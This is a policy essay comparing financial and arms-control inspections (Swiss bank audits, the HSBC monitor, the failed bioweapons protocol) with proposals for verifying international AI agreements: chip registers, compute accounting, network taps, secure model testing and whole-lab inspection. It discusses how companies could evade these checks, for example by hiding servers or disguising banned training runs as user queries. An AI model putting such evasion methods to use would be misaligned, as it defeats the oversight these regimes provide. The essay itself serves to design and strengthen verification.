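The Swiss banks had agreed to the audit under heavy pressure. Holocaust survivors were suing them in New York, and American state and city officials, whose pension funds were valuable clients, threatened to stop doing business with them. Union Bank of Switzerland also needed American approval for a merger. Even so, in January 1997 a night guard at that bank found old records waiting to be shredded, a month after Switzerland had banned the destruction of such files. In 1998, before the auditors had finished, the largest banks agreed to pay $1.25 billion to settle the lawsuits.

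Secrecy still caused problems afterwards. The Banking Commission let the banks publish about 21,000 account holders' names in 2001 so that heirs could come forward. But the claims tribunal could mostly search only the accounts the auditors had marked, not all 4.1 million, so an heir whose relative had used a false name or a Swiss lawyer might find nothing.

### A monitor inside HSBC

Volcker's auditors examined past conduct, while a corporate monitor works inside a company for years to see whether it changes. In December 2012 HSBC, a British bank with business in about 80 countries, admitted that poor controls had allowed drug traffickers to launder at least $881 million through it. It had also moved money for customers in countries under American sanctions. The bank paid $1.9 billion and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice, which filed criminal charges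 but promised to drop them after five years if HSBC met the agreement's terms.

HSBC had to accept and pay for a monitor, the former New York prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, who began work in July 2013. He could examine records, visit offices and question employees around the world, as far as local law allowed. British regulators had demanded a similar review, and Cherkasky carried out both, which helped him get access because the bank was based in London. If HSBC obstructed him, prosecutors could revive the charges. If convicted, the bank might have lost its licence to operate in the United States, and it would then have struggled to move dollars for its customers.

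Cherkasky's report of January 2015 was about 1,000 pages long. Prosecutors gave the court a short public summary, which described real progress but also slow improvement, outdated technology and resistance from some senior managers. They filed the full report under seal. Later that year Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania, wrote to the judge asking to read it.

The judge, John Gleeson, ordered the release of an edited version in January 2016. He reasoned that he was supervising the agreement and could not do so in secret. The bank and the prosecutors appealed. They argued that employees would stop speaking frankly to monitors, that criminals would learn where the bank's defences were weak, and that foreign regulators would be less willing to let a monitor in if his findings might become public. The last point was serious because Cherkasky had depended on regulators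 in places such as Hong Kong and Malaysia.

An appeals court sided with the bank in July 2017. It held that a judge has no general duty to supervise such an agreement unless there are signs of misconduct, so the report was not a court record that the public had a right to see. The decision also showed that the court's backing had added little to Cherkasky's power, which came from the prosecutors. They could decide with little outside scrutiny whether HSBC had done enough, and they dropped the charges that December. In 2024 another appeals court told a lower court to reconsider whether journalists could obtain parts of the report under freedom of information law.

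Leaked bank reports that journalists published in 2020 showed that HSBC had moved millions of dollars for an investment fraud while Cherkasky was monitoring the bank. HSBC had reported the suspicious payments to the authorities, so its controls had improved enough to notice them but not to stop them. Without the monitor's full report, outsiders cannot tell whether he had warned about this weakness.

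### What finance has that arms control lacks

When HSBC sends a payment to another bank, both banks record it, so an inspector who doubts one set of books can check the other. An auditor can likewise ask a company's bank or customers to confirm a balance. Chemical inspectors get some of the same help from invoices, but a secret workshop that makes its own ingredients has no customer with a matching record.

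Financial regulators can also borrow inspectors from private companies. Volcker's committee found hundreds of qualified accountants within months to search the Swiss banks, because private companies already employed thousands of people who knew how to read bank records and keep them confidential. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA can expand like that for a busy year. But borrowed inspectors have divided loyalties. The accounting firms that searched the Swiss banks also earned fees from banks as ordinary auditors.

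Financial regulation's greatest advantage is a penalty that private firms help to enforce. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must agree before they act against a state, whereas thousands of banks respond to a grey listing without waiting for a vote. This pressure works only on companies that need foreign money or customers, and it works slowly. South Africa spent almost three years on the grey list, and the American trading ban originally took effect only after three years of refused inspections. Such a delay does little harm while a bank improves its controls, but a company making something dangerous could finish it in that time.

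## What changes when the company is richer than its inspectors?

Banks and auditors let foreign regulators in because they needed American investors or dollars. The largest AI companies need investors and customers too, but they are far richer than any organisation that might inspect them. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, or roughly $250 million a day. At the start of 2026, it planned to spend about twice as much that year.

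OPCW members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). The table converts these sums at about $1.15 to the euro.

| Annual budget, 2026 | In dollars | Time Alphabet took to invest as much in 2025 |
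|---|---|---|
| OPCW, verification only | $38 million | Under 4 hours |
| OPCW, total | $95 million | 9 hours |
| IAEA, verification only | $197 million | 19 hours |
| IAEA, total regular budget | $508 million | 2 days |

Alphabet spends this money on computers and buildings, not on resisting inspectors, so the table shows only what such a company could afford. The inspectorates also struggle to collect what they are owed. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, IAEA members still had not paid €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total.

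### What the money buys

A very large company has better-paid experts, more money for lawyers and lobbyists, more places where it can do its work, and a home government that wants it to succeed. These advantages need different remedies.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It gives no source for either range, but both are plausible. Recent IAEA job notices offered mid-level inspectors a tax-free base salary of about $65,000, plus a supplement for the cost of living in Vienna. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax return, and pay in the field has risen a lot since then.

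Inspectors who know less than the company may end up relying on its staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX airliner on its behalf. In 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

A company with a large legal budget can contest a penalty for years. In May 2009 the European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers. Intel fought the decision for 15 years, and in October 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that the fine could not stand. The judges found real flaws in the Commission's analysis, so the challenge was more than a delaying tactic, but few companies could have paid lawyers and economists for that long. Lobbying is cheaper, but Meta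 still reported spending about $24 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, almost two-thirds of what the OPCW has for verification in 2026.

Large AI companies can also move work between countries quickly. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, which US export rules kept out of China. A company with its own data centres in a dozen countries could move work between them without carrying drives across borders.

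A company's importance to its home state is the hardest advantage to offset. While American officials were deciding whether to prosecute HSBC in 2012, Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the head of the Federal Reserve about the risks to financial stability. Republican staff of a congressional committee later reported that senior Justice Department officials had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute the bank. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened trade measures against the EU the same day.

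### How the biological weapons protocol failed

The drug industry had several of these advantages in the 1990s, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to agree on a system of inspection. In 1995, negotiators in the Ad Hoc Group began work on a protocol that would add inspectors to the 1972 convention. Dando notes in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* that the group's mandate already required it to protect sensitive commercial information.

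By 2001 the group had a draft built around declarations, random visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected breaches. In August 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, set out the positions of the American drug industry's trade association and a scientists' group. Both accepted annual declarations and investigations based on evidence. The industry rejected visits to sites that were not under suspicion because it thought the risk to companies' secrets and reputations outweighed the benefit. It also wanted each site's managers, not government officials, to decide what inspectors could see.

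The chemical industry had accepted routine visits, but the drug industry would accept only the equivalent of challenge inspections, the kind governments are most reluctant to request.

Drug companies had more reason than chemical makers to worry about visitors. A single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment, and the layout of a production line may itself be a secret. In 1994, the State Department had also mishandled a visit it arranged for Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) quotes the heads of three industry associations, who called the proposed clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections".

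Both sides could cite practice visits as evidence. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) list eleven reports of such visits between 1996 and 2000, at vaccine plants, drug factories and defence laboratories in countries including Britain, Germany and Iran, and conclude that the visits posed minimal risk to secrets. The United States held its own trial at a government-owned site. According to Brown, a US Commerce Department official, the visitors learned only limited confidential business information, but it was "almost impossible" to show that no weapons work was under way. When staff closed an area and offered other evidence, the visitors became more suspicious of that area.

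These results are compatible. A company can protect its secrets during a visit, but the visit may then prove very little, especially in biology. Chemical inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out. A single bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and, in ideal conditions, can divide every 15 minutes. After ten hours it could have doubled 40 times:

2⁴⁰ × 10⁻¹² grams ≈ 1.1 grams

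An operator could therefore destroy a stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a sample too small to find.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His statement appears in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (State Department, International Information Programs, 2001). Mahley said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant, that their number and locations kept changing, and that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. He also said the draft would endanger commercial secrets and the country's research on defence against biological weapons, the largest such programme any participant had described.

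Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft covered only the most relevant sites and allowed at most seven random visits a year in any country, each by up to four people for up to two days. The US Food and Drug Administration already made about 22,000 inspections a year. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that American companies had not lost their secrets through chemical inspections, and that he was confident of protecting biological sites equally well.

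They assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide and a 3.6% chance of a visit each year, so a typical site would be visited about once every 28 years. This is a good answer to the complaint about burdens on industry, but it also supports Mahley's case that the visits would deter nobody. Pearson and colleagues argued that the visits were meant mainly to build confidence, and that a cheat could never be sure of escaping one.

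Mahley denied that drug companies had decided the matter. In International Information Programs' *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said all the relevant agencies had weighed the draft's security benefits against its drawbacks. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted definitions that could have shielded a secret programme, while Iran, China and others demanded an end to Western export controls, and any one country could block agreement. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation, so he had a reason to blame other countries too, but those countries had put their demands in writing.

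Industry probably had more influence on the draft protocol than on the decision to reject it. According to an Arms Control Association article, the United States insisted on narrower declarations than European governments wanted, partly to protect its drug companies. Each concession made the protocol less likely to detect violations, which strengthened the case for rejecting it. The Pentagon and the CIA had their own reasons to keep visitors away from secret research, so the companies did not have to defeat the protocol themselves.

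American officials went further that December, when John Bolton, a senior State Department official, demanded an end to the negotiations on the last day of a review conference, according to another account from the Arms Control Association. The conference adjourned for almost a year. Some people in the industry still thought inspection was possible. In a report from the think tank CSIS (2004), more than a dozen senior drug-industry scientists and managers planned trial inspections to test whether monitors could work without exposing trade secrets.

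Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members set up a new working group. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025. By August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the draft would not establish inspections, and its section on verification mainly lists topics that later talks might cover. An Italian ambassador warned that the process could implode without a deal at the last session, scheduled for 7–11 December according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026).

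### When does it pay to refuse?

A company that cares only about money gains by refusing inspectors when

V > p × F + M

where V is the value of keeping them out, p is the probability of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and M is the profit the company expects to lose because countries close their markets to it.

Suppose a company with $100 billion in annual revenue is breaking an agreement. If inspectors find out, it will have to delay a product and lose $600 million in profit. It thinks it has a 50% chance of being penalized if it refuses inspection, and it expects no country to close its market to the company.

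| Penalty for refusing | Size | Expected cost | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $10 million | $5 million | Gains $595 million |
| 1% of turnover | $1 billion | $500 million | Gains $100 million |
| 10% of turnover | $10 billion | $5 billion | Loses $4.4 billion |

The fixed fine is slightly more than the penalty for a year of refusal under the US chemical inspection law at its original rate. It would not deter this company even if the company were certain to be fined. A fine at the EU's 1% limit for obstruction would deter it only if the chance of a penalty were above 60%.

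Losing access to a market can cost a company more than a fine. If one region brings in a fifth of the company's $100 billion annual revenue and a quarter of that is profit, the company earns $5 billion a year there. A 20% chance of losing that market for a year has an expected cost of $1 billion, which is enough to make refusal unprofitable even without a fine.

Fines based on turnover are a weak penalty for AI companies with little or no revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had nothing on sale, so a percentage of its turnover would have been close to zero. A law could instead base the fine on spending or valuation. Even then, executives who thought that building a powerful system first was worth hundreds of billions of dollars might treat any fine as a business cost, so a government would also need the power to shut down their data centre.

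Honest companies also have reasons to refuse, because inspectors might learn their secrets. Managed access lowers V much more for an honest company than for a cheat, which needs to hide what the inspectors are looking for. If the protections are good, a refusal therefore becomes stronger evidence that something is wrong.

### Paying and protecting the inspectors

Money is the easiest gap to close. The European Central Bank supervises a little over 100 of the euro area's largest banking groups and charges banks for the cost. A formula based on size and risk sets each bank's share, and banks cannot bargain over it. The fees for 2023 came to about €650 million, nearly twenty times the OPCW's verification budget for 2026. A 0.1% levy on Alphabet's 2025 investment would have raised $91 million, almost enough to run the whole OPCW for a year. If companies paid the inspectors directly, inspections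 would also depend less on governments paying their contributions on time.

Charging companies for inspections risks giving them influence over the inspectors. American drug makers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and every five years the agency negotiates terms with them, including deadlines for its decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. A fixed formula with no performance targets, like the one for banks, gives companies less to bargain over.

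Inspectorates can borrow experts they cannot afford to hire. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq relied heavily on specialists whom governments lent and paid. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. The commission's successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll. Engineers on loan from an AI company would have a similar conflict of interest, since they would expect to return to it or join a rival. Some specialists will take a pay cut to work for a public body. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind while advertising salaries of up to about £145,000.

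Cooling-off periods stop inspectors from moving straight to the companies they inspected, but they would not have prevented one of the worst leaks from the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the Board, who brought confidential documents with him. Staff still at the Board then leaked lists of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect. One of them was looking for a job at the firm. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle a case over the leaks and over cheating on internal training tests. A ban on working for the firm might have made a leak less tempting, but it would also have made the inspector's job harder to fill. Recruitment would be even harder at the OPCW, which makes most staff leave after seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise because of this limit. An inspectorate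 with both rules would probably have to pay people during the cooling-off period.

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from an experiment on who chooses the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the state regulator in 473 factories. For about half, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

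Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited cut pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model. But the same auditing firms often worked under both systems and told the truth much more often under the new one, which suggests that the way they were hired and paid was the main problem.

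Executives have more to lose by refusing an inspection if they are personally liable. Shareholders bear most of a $1 billion fine, but the executive serves the prison sentence. After Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests, American police arrested one of its managers, Oliver Schmidt, at the end of a holiday in Florida in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to seven years. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. The threat of prison therefore works best on executives who live in the prosecuting country or want to travel there.

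### A few large doors

Large companies are easier to inspect in some ways. Mahley's strongest argument against the biological protocol was that nobody could list all the relevant sites, let alone visit them. Even with the 241 inspections planned for 2027, the OPCW would visit each industrial site about once every 21 years on average. If the same number of inspections covered ten companies with five important sites each, every site would receive nearly five visits a year.

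An inspectorate could also keep inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear power plant, limits how long each inspector can remain at one plant, and recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a power plant, since it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Its owner also has thousands of employees, any of whom might report a breach, and usually has customers and lenders who would notice a scandal.

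This argument is strong for a company's main sites, and it makes the shortage of inspectors look much less serious. It is weaker for work the company moves to rented computers, and it doesn't address the problem of a government that wants to protect its most valuable firm. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse a powerful rival first. The company's home state would still have to let the inspectors in.

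## What would inspectors examine at an AI company?

An AI data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a banned model or running a permitted one. Inspectors would learn little from a tour, so an agreement would have to specify what they should measure. Governments could choose from at least five things, which require different evidence and kinds of access.

| What inspectors would check | Main evidence | Access they would need | State of the methods in 2026 |
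|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Serial numbers, sales records, cameras, power use | Data centres and chip factories | Inspectors could start now; chips that prove their own location need more work |
| Size of training runs | Job logs, code, power and network readings | Computers, logs and perhaps code | Possible with access to code; methods that keep code secret are at the pilot stage |
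| What a model can do | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | The model, directly or through a protected computer | Tests exist but may miss dangerous abilities |
| Internal use of AI for research | Job queues, code changes, messages, interviews | Offices, staff and internal records | People could do this now; instruments alone could not |
| Security practices | Access records, building checks, trial break-ins | Security staff and systems | Ordinary auditing methods would work |

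Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions. Most AI chips can do both.

Governments currently check very little of this. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, writes that no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them.

### Counting the chips

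Most proposals start with chips because they are expensive, specialised and hard to make. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set three goals for verification: locating the chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming the results of tests on a model. They assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, which is a harder case than a company acting alone.

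Inspectors could pursue the first goal with existing tools. Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, check a random sample and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips when they wrote, whereas developers can split one training run across several small data centres.

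A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to timed signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply cannot have come from far away. But the chip would have to sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected a secure version to take two to five years.

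Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 at the time, to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have to submit a register of these chips within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so owners could not report working chips as broken and keep using them.

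Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips that factories have made with the number that governments have declared, much as chemical inspectors calculate a mass balance. But a small error would matter a great deal. If factories had made 10 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the other 100,000, working together, could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Inspectors would not know how many of those missing chips were broken or scattered among small owners.

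The draft also provides for challenge inspections, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. However, its Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no single council member can veto an inspection.

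### Finding out what the chips did

For the second goal, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". The data centre's owner keeps a log of every job, and inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run.

The simplest way for inspectors to confirm a computing job is to read its code, which requires little new technology but a lot of trust. They could instead re-run a sample of jobs in a second data centre that both sides trusted, and receive only a yes-or-no result. It would be difficult to build a data centre that neither side suspected of leaking information.

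Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but answering written questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, the owner's image and video services would get worse, because they also need fast connections.

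Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine such methods into six layers of verification. Each layer should be able to detect violations on its own, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The first three use equipment:

- Security features inside the chips record traces of what they do.
- Taps on the network cables show whether the data passing between chips matches the declared jobs.
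- Sensors such as power meters show whether the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips did.

Three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could set these up fairly quickly, but a small, loyal team might keep its secret. Monitoring equipment could provide more exact evidence once it works. Features inside the chips would reveal the most, but both sides would have to trust the chips' suppliers. Taps and sensors could be fitted to existing chips, although Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with both.

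Engineers have begun to build some of this equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two trials under way in August 2026. Amodo, a hardware firm, was building a system to tap the network and re-run jobs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was testing equipment on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tried to defeat it. The team publishes its results, including failures.

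Verifying a whole data centre is much harder than verifying a single rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding targets for checking that chips run only finished models. For example, inspectors might have to account for more than 95% of the computation or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the targets. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, was still recommending that government and industry work together to build a fully verifiable data centre.

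### A data centre with 50,000 chips

The Virginia data centre from the earlier discussion of warrants shows how precise inspectors would have to be. Suppose the company declares 50,000 H100 chips in 6,250 servers. In its log for the past 90 days, it records that the chips spent 95% of their time answering users, 3% on small approved training runs, and 2% idle or under repair. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as the draft treaty does.

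The inspectors first work out how much computing was available:

50,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 108 million chip-hours

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the limit takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.64% of the total. The whole data centre could finish it in 14 hours, or in less than six at the faster rate that Scher and colleagues assume. To rule out a banned run by accounting alone, inspectors must therefore explain more than 99.3% of the chips' time.

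Inspectors would start with the hardware. Suppose the company has secretly moved 63 servers, about 1% of its total, to another building. Their 504 chips could complete a banned training run in 57 days. If the inspectors select 300 servers at random to open and check by serial number, they have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. Cameras would then have to show that nobody moved the remaining servers before the next visit.

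Next, the inspectors sample the log. The company has to submit it before knowing which entries they will choose, as some enrichment plants do with their cylinder records. Suppose the company has disguised a banned run as ordinary questions from users. If the inspectors divide the log into pieces of 100 chip-hours and re-run 465 of them at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false piece. The re-runs would use 0.04% of the computing that the data centre did. This calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry, which engineers have not yet shown. Re-running even a true entry can give slightly different results, and a cheating company would design its false entries to pass.

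Inspectors would also need to check the idle time, because 2% of the total is enough for three banned runs. Power meters would help, since idle chips use much less electricity. Inspectors would also compare the model at the end of each approved training run with the model at the start of the next, in case the company had split one large run into several small ones.

If everything matched, the inspectors could conclude that the declared chips were present and had probably not been used for a banned run in those 90 days. They could not tell whether the company had trained a model elsewhere, whether its models were safe, or what its staff had used those models for.

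A higher limit would make the inspectors' job much easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for closer government scrutiny. A run of that size would use 64% of the data centre's time for the quarter, so the inspectors could rule it out by explaining a little over 36% of the log.

The limit also affects which methods are useful. If the company divided the site into isolated groups of 128 chips, a group could still reach 10²⁴ operations in about 226 days. It could reach the draft treaty's lower limit of 10²³ for post-training (further training of an existing model) in 23 days. Restricting the connections would protect well against very large runs, but enforcing the draft's limits would also require other checks. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands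 of chips for several months. At the same rate per chip, 5,000 chips working for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 16 times the draft's 10²⁴ limit.

### Testing models and protecting them

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the model can do, so governments may also want to test the model itself, which is Scher and Thiergart's third goal. Inspectors would need to know that the company had given them the right model and not a weaker copy. They might also need to keep their tests secret, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a company that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

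A protected area of a chip could deal with much of this. Both sides would approve the test program in advance, the chip would confirm that it was using the same weights as the public product, and each side would see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a similar demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which code that all parties could inspect ran on private data from more than one organisation.

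But a secure test may still be a poor one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a March 2026 update on Scher and Thiergart's work, notes that AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators can test them. A good result may mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers did not know what to ask.

Inspectors would also have to check the company's security, because a thief who copied the model's weights could run it at a site the inspectors didn't know about. They could examine who has permission to copy the weights, review the access records and watch specialists try to break in. A detailed report on the company's security would also help thieves, so an inspector from a rival state might receive only a pass or fail result, while the company's own government or a neutral body did the detailed work.

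### Inspectors inside the laboratory

An agreement might also limit the use of AI to develop better AI. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. Rapid automated progress could leave people little time to notice a dangerous system or prepare for it.

Checks on chips are badly suited to enforcing such a limit because a model writing code for a customer may perform almost the same arithmetic as one writing code for its own successor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that training a new model is much easier to detect than dangerous use of an existing one. They were not greatly worried, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up research much. That assumption is now out of date. IFP reports that Anthropic's models significantly outperform people given the same amount of time on a task that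 involves making AI training faster.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with access to offices and data centres. They could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and they could question employees.

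Inspectors would first check whether the jobs that used the most computing power were part of research to make models more capable. They could enforce limits on how long AI agents worked without supervision and how much computing power the company devoted to its own use. They could also make sure that a person, not an AI system, started each training run. They would compare the model before and after post-training and look at which skills the training data covered. An agreement could then permit work on medicine, for example, while restricting other kinds.

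Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, say the system would need no new inventions. They write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so granting access could be as simple as letting inspectors read them. Company AI agents could help search the files, which would save a lot of time, but inspectors would have to check that a suspect company's software was not overlooking things. They would also depend on logs that the company controlled.

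Inspectors would have a manageable number of people to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical to the most advanced work. Their draft treaty would also put American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Neither monitoring researchers nor placing auditors would cover a hidden team in a military building unless inspectors could trace its chips.

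### Would anyone agree to this?

Harack, a researcher affiliated with Oxford, prefers verification by software to human inspection because people remember what they see. Both sides can read a program line by line before it runs and confirm that it will report only the agreed result, but they cannot confirm the same of an inspector who has spent a month reading a competitor's plans. Companies and states that would refuse a human visitor might accept the program.

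The program runs on hardware that a powerful government may be able to break into. Harack thinks current protected chips are probably good enough for commercial work but should not be trusted to protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China. The proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both sides supervise. The company would run its jobs at its own facilities and record a digital fingerprint of the data. Later, it would bring the data to the neutral site, where a computer would confirm that the fingerprint matched and check whether the work had followed the rules. Harack estimates that a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

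Choussat and Khoja reply that waiting is unnecessary because AI secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on the company's messaging system. Spies can bribe staff or break into the network. On this view, inspectors would learn little beyond what a capable government could already steal.

Some evidence suggests that security at AI companies is weak. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. The fifth level is intended to stop the most capable states. IFP also recommends that the US government help companies prevent the theft of weights and "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

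But a spy obtains only some documents, at some risk, and may not know whether they are complete or current. An inspector could legally read the whole archive every day and ask the staff to explain it. The archive might also contain customers' data or military work that has never leaked. If secrets were as easy to steal as Choussat and Khoja suggest, companies and governments would have less reason to spend so much on protecting them.

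Their argument also conflicts with an agreement's need to improve security at AI companies. Inspectors cannot control a model that thieves have copied. As security improved, fewer secrets would leak, so the inspectors' access would become more valuable to a rival. If the agreement then collapsed, each country could resume the race with the other's best methods.

Choussat and Khoja point out that Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand. The inspectors could count the warheads under covers and did not read the designs. Their inspections are a good precedent for counting chips but a poor one for reading every message in a research laboratory.

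The leak argument therefore reduces the concern about inspection but does not remove it. The draft treaty offers a compromise for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The company would have to show inspectors its training code and data before starting a run, but the inspectors would read them on site, under supervision, and could not take any storage devices away. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, so either country could delay the other's companies.

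Whether governments should wait for better hardware depends on what they want to limit. They could start counting chips now, while private checks on large training runs may be worth waiting a few years for. Verifying limits on automated research would require people in the laboratory even if the hardware worked perfectly, because somebody has to judge what the research is for.

### Where the chemical and nuclear comparisons fail

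Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that verifying AI is fundamentally different from verifying earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. The strongest reason is that the same chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day, without anyone touching them.

Uranium enrichment is the closest comparison, but inspectors can measure the physical difference between reactor fuel and bomb material, while a dangerous AI model may be a file of the same size as a harmless one. Enrichment also tends to leave particles behind, whereas a chip may keep no trace of a job once somebody has erased its memory.

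Watching the gate, as the Soviet inspectors did in Utah, would not help much either, because someone can send a model over a network or carry it out on a drive. Inspectors could also arrive too late, since the Virginia data centre could complete several banned runs during the five days' notice that most chemical plants receive. AI inspectors would need continuous monitoring or records that the company could not alter afterwards.

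The comparison works better for the supply of equipment. Belfield notes that each of the civilian goods on the international list of nuclear-related exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A few inspectors at these companies could therefore track most new chips from the time they are made, but they would still have to find the millions already in use.

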